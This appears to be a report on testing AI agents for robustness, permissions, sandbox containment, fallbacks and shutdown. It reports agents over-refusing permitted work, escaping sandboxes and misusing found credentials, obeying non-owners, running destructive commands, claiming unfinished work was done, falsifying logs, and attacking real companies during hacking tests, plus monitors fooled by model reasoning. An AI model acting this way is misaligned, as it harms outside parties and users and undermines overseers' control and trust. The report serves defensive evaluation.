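An agent can also fail when nobody is attacking it, because a tool breaks or returns bad data. Engineers test for this with fault injection, in which a program between the agent and its tools alters one response at a chosen step. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a version that records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one of them changed. After making a repair, the developer can test the agent against exactly the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. The failing agents seldom crashed and more often confidently used a wrong result.

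Kraishan (2026) measured this difference in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* by giving six models 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and introducing one fault into most runs. In some runs, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed setting, each of which produced an error message. In others, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

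Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8 percent of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs in which the tool had worked correctly, so the 58.8 percent overstates how well they detected wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. Models that reason at length before acting noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plans more often, but they recovered no more often.

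The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and older DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the strongest current models may notice more.

A battery can easily miss faults that return plausible but wrong results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90 percent of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, which all produce an error message. The rest are incomplete, unreadable or empty responses. An agent could handle all of these and still pay an invoice based on a day-old bank balance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests plausible wrong results separately, so good scores on obvious faults don't hide bad scores on these.

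That test setup also gives each step its own chance of a fault. At 10 percent per step, a ten-step task has a 65 percent chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 19 percent for a two-step task. Testers should therefore compare agents on tasks of similar length.

How long a fault lasts also matters. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026), most faults were permanent, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion from the same family, though larger models from other families may differ. A low score is hard to interpret when a fault is permanent. If the payment service never comes back, the invoice agent can't finish the task and should stop and report the problem, but a test that rewards only completion would count that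 as a failure.

Kraishan's study shows two ways to misjudge such tests. He had a model judge from an agent's words whether the agent had detected a fault, without indicating whether there was one. The model agreed with a human 85.9 percent of the time, but an agent that detected a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. He judged recovery by whether the run ended in the same state as a run without faults. Two runs without faults matched only 63.3 percent of the time, because the models vary from run to run. Against that baseline, only the fault that made a tool vanish clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 percent. Testers who expected a perfect match would have blamed all four faults for differences that were mostly due to chance.

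Harm can also occur when the final states match. If the invoice agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the manager, no account changes, but the manager may make a bad decision.

### Passing by refusing to work

To pass its robustness test, the invoice agent must make no wrong payments and hand off every unreadable invoice to a person. An agent that paid nothing and sent every document to a person would also pass, because it would never pay a forged invoice, obey a hidden instruction or act on a wrong balance.

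Test batteries include legitimate requests as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic gives its coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones that look similar, such as checking a website for weaknesses, and runs each ten times. Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4 percent of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 83.6 percent, but helped with 99.7 percent of the permitted ones. Training can also change the balance between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones.

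The trade-off is not always this direct. Ma and colleagues also tested the models on their 742 harmless conversations. GPT-5.4 was the hardest model to attack but completed only 85.0 percent of the harmless tasks. GLM-5.1 completed 94.6 percent, and agent-specific attacks succeeded against it only slightly more often (16.7 percent of cases, compared with 15.2 percent for GPT-5.4).

Refusals can be hard to see in test results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test made up of long tasks, about 35 percent of which Fable 5 refused. Its safeguards wrongly flagged science questions as dangerous and passed the work to an older model, and only a separate log recorded the switch. The evaluators reported one score for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and another that included the older model's work.

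The company could add a second criterion for its invoice agent, such as paying at least 95 percent of genuine invoices without help. Some of the genuine invoices should share a suspicious feature with the forgeries. For example, a supplier that has changed banks will send new account details, as a thief would, and the agent should hand both invoices to a person. But holding back an invoice because the supplier has a new logo creates work without preventing fraud.

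## Does the system stay within its permissions?

The invoice agent has to read invoices, look up purchase orders and send payments of up to $10,000. It has no reason to add suppliers, change their bank details or open personnel files. Access-control tests show whether it can do these things and whether it tries to. They also cover whose instructions it follows and how quickly the company can cut off its access.

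| What testers check | Test on the invoice agent | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Its permissions are as narrow as the task allows | Remove one permission at a time and rerun ordinary work | Ordinary work fails without any one of the remaining permissions |
| The surrounding software enforces them | Send forbidden commands with the agent's own credentials | The payment system rejects and records every one |
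| The model leaves alone any access it finds but was not given | Leave a decoy password where the agent will come across it | The agent reports the password and never uses it |
| The model obeys only people entitled to instruct it | Have an employee from another department order a payment | The agent pays nothing and tells the manager |
| The company can withdraw access at once | Cancel the agent's credentials halfway through a batch | No system accepts another command from the agent |

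Some of these tests check what the software around the model allows it to do, while the decoy and the unauthorized order check what the model tends to do when nothing stops it.

### Testing the enforcement

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. A company that sets up its agent by copying an accountant's login breaks this rule, because the agent can then do everything the accountant can. Testers can find unneeded permissions by switching them off one at a time and replaying a month of invoices. If nothing fails, they leave the permission off. A month may not include rare jobs such as year-end corrections, but the agent can hand those to a person.

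Testers bypass the model and send forbidden commands directly to the software it uses. If they only asked the agent to add a supplier and it declined, they wouldn't learn whether the payment system would have blocked the request. Ordinary software applies a fixed rule the same way each time, so one attempt per rule is usually enough until somebody changes the settings, whereas finding a rare model error takes thousands of trials.

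The harder job is finding every route to a forbidden action. A payment system might refuse a new supplier on its web page but accept one in an uploaded spreadsheet. Permitted routes need testing too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes how Anthropic sets fixed limits on an agent's files, network and running programs, and how it revised its designs after failures, some of them through permitted outgoing connections. If an invoice agent may email receipts to suppliers, it can email them anything else it can read, unless another control inspects the message. Testers can plant a harmless marked document and see whether they can get the agent to email it out.

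### Testing the model's inclination

Fixed limits can't separate proper payments from improper ones of the same size. The payment system will send $9,000 to a verified supplier whether or not the goods arrived. Testers may also miss gaps in the limits, and the harm then depends on how often the model uses them. Suppose the agent meets such a gap on one invoice in 100, or 30 times in 3,000 invoices. A model that uses the gap a third of the time would overstep about ten times. A model that uses it 1 percent of the time would probably not overstep at all.

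Good inclinations can't replace enforcement either. Anthropic explains in an engineering article that instructions, filters and training shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it can do. Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's actions before they run and catches about 83 percent of overeager ones, so roughly one in six gets through. The document assistant can't change or send anything, so the company might reasonably concentrate on testing enforcement. The invoice agent needs tests of both inclinations and enforcement, because one mistake in either can send money that can't be recovered.

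A decoy credential looks useful, opens nothing real and alerts the testers if anyone tries it. It works best when the agent finds it during an ordinary task that would be easier with it. Testers should also include less dramatic temptations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal harm in these cases, but an invoice agent that behaved the same way might submit a supplier's change-of-bank form because a payment had bounced.

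### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026 with less sandbox-breaking behavior than its predecessors, according to the headline of *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The figures on this behavior come from two separate tests: an escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, and Siren, which has more than 1,700. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports both.

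| Model | Escape evaluation: used material from outside the sandbox | Siren: misused material from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about four scenarios in the escape evaluation, too few to rank them. The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

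*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something outside the sandbox would help with the task, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, but nobody tells the model that it may leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that each weakened sandbox sits inside a hardened one, so a model that gets out can't reach anything real.

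Siren distinguishes between a model reaching outside its permissions, using what it finds there, and using it in a way no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Only the last counts as misuse in the table. The newest models still reached outside their permissions in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. A company therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before it compares models. For the invoice agent, any attempt to use a credential that nobody gave it should count as a failure. An agent that opens the wrong folder, stops and reports it has done roughly what the company would want.

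The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models reached outside the sandbox. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six plain rules, including one to stop and speak up when something was missing, made every model 68 to 96 percent less likely to do so. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A company should test its agent with the exact instructions it will use, and again whenever someone rewrites them.

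A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7 percent of scenarios, and five of the six never misused anything.

Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any technical barrier. Siren can't support that conclusion, because every barrier in it has a deliberate gap. According to 杨's report, Anthropic cautions that these measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox, and that the rates don't predict how often models escape in real use. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the scenarios were unusually tempting.

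### Whose orders the agent follows

For *Agents of Chaos* in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers test a group of working agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source platform that Ma and colleagues attacked in their tests. Each had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account, access to a shared chat server and a shell where it could run any command. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could ask the agents for help, pretend to be someone else or try to break things.

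Every agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, in which agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and accepted false identities, among other failures. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

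In one case, someone who was not an agent's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, but after she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account. She confirmed when asked, and the agent lost access to its own mail without properly checking that the secret was gone. The confirmation step worked as designed but gave no protection, because the agent asked the person making the request to confirm instead of asking its owner.

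A study like this can prove that a failure is possible, since one example is enough. It can't establish how often the failure occurs, and Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate that. It also doesn't show how a carefully configured agent would have done, because they gave the agents unrestricted shell access and let them edit their own operating instructions. They ignored OpenClaw's security advice that the platform is not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels. The cases are good evidence of what that advice protects against.

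Testers can turn such cases into a fixed test with a known number of trials. For the invoice agent, they could write 300 unrelated orders from people with no authority over it, some using the manager's name. If the agent obeyed none of them, testers could rule out a failure rate above 1 percent for similar orders. The set should also include orders from the manager's real account.

Authority also depends on the action. The manager may be allowed to approve a $15,000 invoice but not to raise the agent's payment limit. Where possible, software should check who is signed in before a consequential order reaches the model, because a display name in a chat window doesn't prove who sent the message.

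### Withdrawing access during a task

Canceling a credential doesn't always end access immediately. Many services check a credential once and then issue a temporary pass. If the invoice agent's pass has 50 minutes left when staff cancel its credential, the agent may keep paying invoices until the pass expires.

Testers should cancel the agent's access halfway through a batch of simulated payments and measure how long any system keeps accepting its commands. They should check everything that might still hold the access, including scheduled jobs, credentials in the agent's memory and any helper agents it has started. They should also try removing a single permission, since the company may want the agent to stop paying invoices but keep reading them. Whoever holds the controls needs to keep them out of the agent's reach, or the agent could restore its own access.

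How the agent reacts to losing access also matters. When a command is rejected, the agent should stop and report which payments it had completed. Testers can leave a decoy credential where the agent could find it to see whether it looks for another way to get access.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers who invite an agent to exceed its permissions need to be sure that it can't act outside the test. From July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during hacking exercises used as cybersecurity tests. In all three cases, the test setup failed to contain the models.

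| Tester | Internet access | What happened | What the setup lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but models escaped through an unknown software flaw | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data | Separation between agents, tasks that all had a solution |
| Anthropic and a contractor | Left open by mistake | Models entered real systems in seven runs | A check of the connections, a stated scope, live monitoring |
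| AISI | Switched on deliberately | Nine of 43 runs took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations | Isolation from the internet |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI incident. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents apart, but they all installed software from one shared store that did not separate its users. About 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had a task that was unintentionally impossible. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the exercise's automatic scorer worked.

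Each agent needed permission only to install software, so a check of one agent's permissions might have found nothing wrong. The weakness appeared when many agents shared the same service. A company that plans to run 50 copies of its invoice agent should test them together.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what the agents under investigation did that week than of the company's safeguards in general.

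Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler cause. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

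Anthropic and the contractor had not checked every path to the internet beforehand, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 runs. The two affected organizations it reached had not noticed either. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. The outside verifiers Hadfield favors could at least require a report, but someone would still have to detect the problem first.

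In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic also revised its first judgment that these were mainly operational failures, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

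The models' behavior and the faulty setup both contributed, but the setup was the part the testers could have fixed beforehand. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

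### Containing a test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside testers who run its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys are stored elsewhere. Testers verify this setup before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

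Every exercise should have a solution within its limits, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way, as they did at OpenAI. Sometimes, though, testers want to see how a model reacts to an impossible task, and Anthropic has added one to its pre-release tests. Such a test needs an outer sandbox like Siren's. Anthropic's January incident also suggests giving the agent a working way to give up.

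The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and state its limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that then finds a connection may treat the whole internet as part of the simulation.

A live monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the agent leaves its permitted scope. Monitoring reasoning alone is unreliable. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its old records, those that reviewed the models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. Testers also need logs that the agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts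 of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

Newer models reduce the danger but don't remove it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

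The company's tests of its invoice agent could cause real losses, even though they involve no hacking. If the simulated bank contains one live credential, a test with forged invoices could pay an actual thief. Before each run, testers should confirm that every account is fictional, that no outgoing email is delivered, and that the real bank rejects every credential the agent holds.

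## What happens when the connection or the AI is lost?

Offline operation can mean that a system keeps working without a network, that it stops safely when it loses something it needs, or that people carry on the work without it. A system can pass a test of one and fail the others. For example, a phone app that stores its own model may answer questions where there is no signal, but the clinic that relies on it may have nobody to answer them if the model breaks.

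A safe state is a condition in which a system can stop without causing harm. A fallback is how a service continues after it loses its AI component.

| Meaning | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The system works without a network | Disconnect the device and run the full battery on the local version | The local version meets the same criteria as the online one, or refuses the tasks on which it doesn't |
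| The system reaches a safe state | Cut off its model, its data and its remote supervisors, one at a time, at each step of a task and for many copies at once | Every copy stops within a set time, leaves no action half finished and obstructs nobody |
| People carry on without it | Switch the AI off for a working day, without letting staff choose the day | Staff finish all urgent work on time, using only what they would have in a real outage |

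A company may not want all three. If the invoice agent kept paying without a connection, it couldn't see that somebody had canceled a purchase order, and nobody could withdraw its access. It should stop instead, as long as staff can pay urgent invoices themselves.

### Working without a network

Developers often make a system work offline by installing a small model on the device. A small model may behave differently from a large online one, so it needs its own safety tests. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) tested an Android assistant that answers questions about pregnancy, newborn care and vaccination. It is designed for places with unreliable connections, such as parts of Nigeria.

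In a test of 45 conversations, an AI judge scored how well two small models used facts from earlier in each conversation. Gemma 4 E2B scored 3.89 out of 4 and Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 2.18, although Qwen took less than half as long per turn and needed 40 percent as much memory. A developer who looked only at speed and memory use would have chosen Qwen, even though it was worse at using what the patient had said earlier.

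Clinicians then rated 150 of Gemma's answers and accepted 147. One reviewer marked one answer as a critical error, and the other two did not. By the formula for trials with one failure, that result rules out only critical-error rates above about 3 percent, even if the questions resemble real ones. The reviewers also differed in strictness, with average completeness scores ranging from 2.63 to 3.97 out of 4.

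The assistant can look up passages in a clinically checked library on the phone. When Okenla and colleagues supplied such passages for 74 questions, 11 answers improved, 52 were about as good, four got worse because of the passage, and seven got lower ratings for unclear reasons. In one case, the assistant was asked which maternal and newborn records to keep, but it received a passage on nutrition and answered about diet. An offline system can't search more widely to correct a poor match.

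Offline performance also depends on the phone. A Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory completed all nine offline requests, taking a median of 14.3 seconds per request, though none of the requests used the library. On a simulated 4 GB phone, Gemma failed to load, and Qwen had not finished its first full answer after ten minutes. Testers should therefore use the weakest phone the developer supports.

The study did not compare either model with a large online one, so it doesn't show what users lose when they go offline. Testers could measure this by giving the offline and online models the same battery of questions and examining every answer that differs, starting with those about emergencies.

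### Stepping down in stages

Some systems have several fallbacks and use them in turn. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe an AI system that schedules observations at a solar telescope on the Chinese coast. A remote language model chooses what to observe based on reports on cloud, image quality and possible solar flares. If the connection fails, the system steps down through four levels.

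| Level | When it applies | What makes the decisions | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The network and the remote model work | The remote model | Under 5 seconds from command to execution |
| 1 | The network fails | A smaller local model, working from plain data summaries | Under 0.1 seconds for the summaries, not yet measured for the model |
| 2 | The local model also fails | The rule-based scheduler that ran the telescope for two and a half years | Under 0.5 seconds |
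| 3 | The scheduler fails | Staff | No figure |

A monitor repeatedly checks whether the remote model responds, and each check times out after five seconds. Three failures in a row move the system to Level 1 in less than a minute. One successful call returns it to Level 0.

Waiting for three failures prevents needless switching. If one check in 100 fails by chance, independently of the others, three in a row will all fail one time in a million (0.01³). But returning after one success could make the system switch back and forth on a poor connection. If half of all checks fail at random, the next check after a switch has an even chance of restoring the remote model, even if the connection hasn't improved. Testers should try an intermittent connection as well as a complete cut, and count the switches.

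The monitor also can't detect a model that responds promptly with bad decisions. Later checks reject any command outside the telescope's physical limits, and Tong and colleagues conclude that the system never becomes less capable than the old scheduler. That doesn't follow, because an exposure can be within the limits and still spoil an observation that the scheduler would have made correctly.

The biggest gap in the testing is the local fallback model. The station lacks the hardware to run it, so nobody has compared its decisions with the remote model's. Tong and colleagues plan to run the finished system on an isolated network using only this local model, so the untested fallback would become the system's normal model. Most of their other tests replayed archived observations, and none covered heavy snow or dust storms.

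### What an outage costs on average

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, estimate the cost of losing a language model that helps control traffic lights. The model turns messages about emergency vehicles into priorities, and a separate controller sets the lights. If the model fails, the controller carries on using queue lengths and waiting times, but no longer knows where an ambulance needs to go. With p as the probability that the model fails, the expected performance is

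(1 − p) × J_full + p × J_fallback

Here J_full is performance with the model and J_fallback is performance without it. In simulations, emergency vehicles waited an average of 23.5 seconds with the model and 72.4 seconds without it. If the model fails 10 percent of the time, the expected wait is 0.9 × 23.5 + 0.1 × 72.4 = 28.4 seconds. At a 50 percent failure rate, it is 47.9 seconds.

The average wait for all vehicles fell slightly without the model, from 77.5 to 74.9 seconds. A test that measured only ordinary traffic would have counted losing the model as an improvement. The paper's throughput figures are harder to use because they don't match the formula. At a 10 percent failure rate, the formula gives 9.37 vehicles per interval, but the paper reports 9.98.

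The simulated failures were independent of one another and of the emergencies, but a real storm can cut the connection and cause accidents at the same time. Suppose the model is down 1 percent of the time, but 10 percent of ambulance trips happen during those outages. The average ambulance waits 28.4 seconds, whereas using 1 percent in the formula would give 24.0. During an outage, the average wait is 72.4 seconds. A pass criterion should therefore limit the wait in fallback mode separately, because a low overall average can hide long waits during outages.

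### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, spent some time in the affected area. Some stopped in the street and blocked traffic.

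The cars' own AI was still working. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested help at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

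City officials agreed that the cars had waited for remote help and described more of the harm. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least once emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco told the state regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

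Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how well the fleet coped, because the company's post doesn't include the number of cars that got stuck. The city also conceded that its own records could not give a complete picture.

A single stopped car is often in a safe state, but many stopped cars can block fire engines and each other. A comment from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

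A single car tested at one dark junction would probably have passed, because a remote worker would have answered its request quickly. A short fleet test might also have missed the problem. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout, but that growing numbers of requests overloaded the system toward evening.

A simulated blackout lasting many hours, with the whole fleet and the actual number of remote workers on duty, would have exposed the weakness. Suppose the workers can answer 100 requests an hour. Cars rarely wait long if they send 20 requests an hour, but at 150 the backlog grows by 50 every hour. After three hours, 150 requests are waiting and a new one takes 90 minutes to reach the front. These figures are invented, but they show how a small staff shortage can produce long waits. The pass criterion could be that no car blocks a lane for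 more than two minutes.

The test should also include the hotline that was supposed to help first responders deal with stuck cars. According to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said the surge that delayed remote assistance and left cars stuck also delayed hotline answers.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo has instead reduced its cars' need for remote help. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars don't have to request help at dark traffic lights.

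That fix depends on a working connection to the cars and covers only dark traffic signals. Gridlock involving Waymo cars returned during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Grading dependence on AI

When the traffic lights failed, police directed traffic by hand. That fallback worked because the city still employed people who knew how. A company that has handed a job to AI may no longer employ anyone who can do it.

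*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that most AI rules cover whether a system is accurate, fair and safe, but not whether the service that relies on it would survive without it. British financial firms already have to identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. Shelby would apply the same method to AI.

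The grading depends on how much losing the AI would harm an important service, and on what could replace the AI. An AI component is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort. It is *degradable* if the service could revert to something simpler, such as manual work or fixed rules. It is *irreducible* if nothing could replace it.

| Tier | Importance to the service | What could replace it | What the firm should do |
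|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing | Tell the board, plan an exit and work to create a replacement |
| 2 | High | Another model, or a simpler process | Rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | Nothing | Monitor it, and make sure important services don't come to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

A customer-service chatbot is in Tier 2 if the firm has a call center that can handle the work. If a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and discards the rules, the model is in Tier 1. Keeping the old rules in working order could move it to Tier 2.

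The invoice agent is in Tier 2 as long as clerks can pay invoices without it. The document assistant is less important, and employees could go back to ordinary search. Shelby's table has no entry for that combination, but Tier 4 is closest. If both systems use the same provider's model, the company should also grade the provider, because one outage would stop both.

A system's tier can differ from its risk class. A model that rarely makes mistakes still belongs in Tier 1 if an important service depends on it and has no substitute for it.

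### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby's central claim is that a written fallback plan protects a service only if the firm can carry it out. Human backup counts only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practice often enough to stay competent. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and treats the component as irreducible, even if the firm has documented it as replaceable. A firm could therefore move its chatbot from Tier 2 to Tier 1 just by cutting call center staff.

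A drill can test all three conditions. Suppose the invoice agent pays 400 invoices a day, 100 of them urgent, and the company has two clerks who can each pay 60. Together they can pay all the urgent invoices, but the backlog grows by 280 a day. If one clerk is on vacation, 40 urgent invoices go unpaid and the company fails the drill. It also fails if the clerks can't tell which invoices are urgent without the agent, or if their bank login depends on the system that is down.

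Keeping clerks for work the agent normally does costs money. The company could reduce the waste by having them process a small share of invoices by hand every week. This would keep them in practice, and the company could use their results to check the agent's work.

Shelby also warns that an AI component can fail without going offline. A credit model may keep scoring applications on time while its decisions get worse because the firm has started serving a different kind of customer. A limit on downtime would not trigger the fallback in this case, so the firm also needs a limit on errors. For example, the company could give the invoice agent 100 test invoices a week and switch to the clerks if it gets more than two wrong. Shelby acknowledges that such monitoring is harder when an outside supplier runs the model and may change it without notice.

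The framework is still a proposal. Its examples are illustrative and its grades are based on judgment, so it provides no evidence yet that firms using it recover faster.

### Requiring a fallback by law

One proposal would have regulators require AI providers to maintain tested fallbacks, much as hospitals must have backup power. Shelby is mainly concerned with firms that lose their AI against their will. This proposal also aims to make it practical to switch off a dangerous model that many services depend on.

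Suppose a provider receives credible reports that copies of its model are planning a cyberattack together, while customers are using the same model to detect attacks. The provider would move those customers to an older, more trusted model and adjust their prompts to suit it. The customers would put human security experts on call until the provider had repaired the fault. The provider and its customers would have planned and tested these steps in advance.

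The main argument for a legal requirement is that a provider earns revenue by keeping its model running, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. Without a requirement, the provider may spend too little on fallbacks and wait too long before using one.

A requirement would also be expensive. Some customers would have to change systems throughout their business, and providers would need to keep older models ready, with enough computing power for a sudden move. Even with preparation, switching models in a hospital or power plant could endanger people if the replacement performed badly.

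The proposal suggests weaker, more trusted models as a starting point but leaves the choice of fallback largely open. An older model isn't necessarily safer. In the attack tests of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, the only attacks that succeeded were against the older model that a safeguard had switched to. A fallback model therefore needs to pass the full battery for the job it would take over, under the load it would face if every customer switched to it at once.

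## Can the system be stopped and its actions undone?

Suppose an update makes the invoice agent ignore agreed discounts, and the agent overpays 40 suppliers before anyone notices. The company has to stop the agent, go back to the previous version, restore the agent's records from before the fault, and get the money back. "Rollback" can mean any of the last three steps, so a company that reports a successful rollback test should state which one it tested.

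| Operation | What it changes | When it is complete | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whether the agent acts | No further payment reaches the bank | The faulty version is still installed |
| Version rollback | The model, instructions or settings | Every copy of the agent runs the old version | The agent's memory holds errors from the faulty version |
| State restore | The agent's memory, files and task list | The agent resumes correctly from the saved point | The agent has no record of payments made since that point |
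| Reversal of effects | Money, messages and records outside the system | The company has its money back or has written it off | The agent may make the same mistake again |

Testers time each operation from the order to its completion. They should also estimate how long a fault would go unnoticed, because the damage grows during that time too.

### Stopping

An order to stop an AI system can fail because the software doesn't carry it out or because the model works around it. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, addresses the second problem by requiring the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027, so the requirement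 is a goal, not evidence of how any model behaves.

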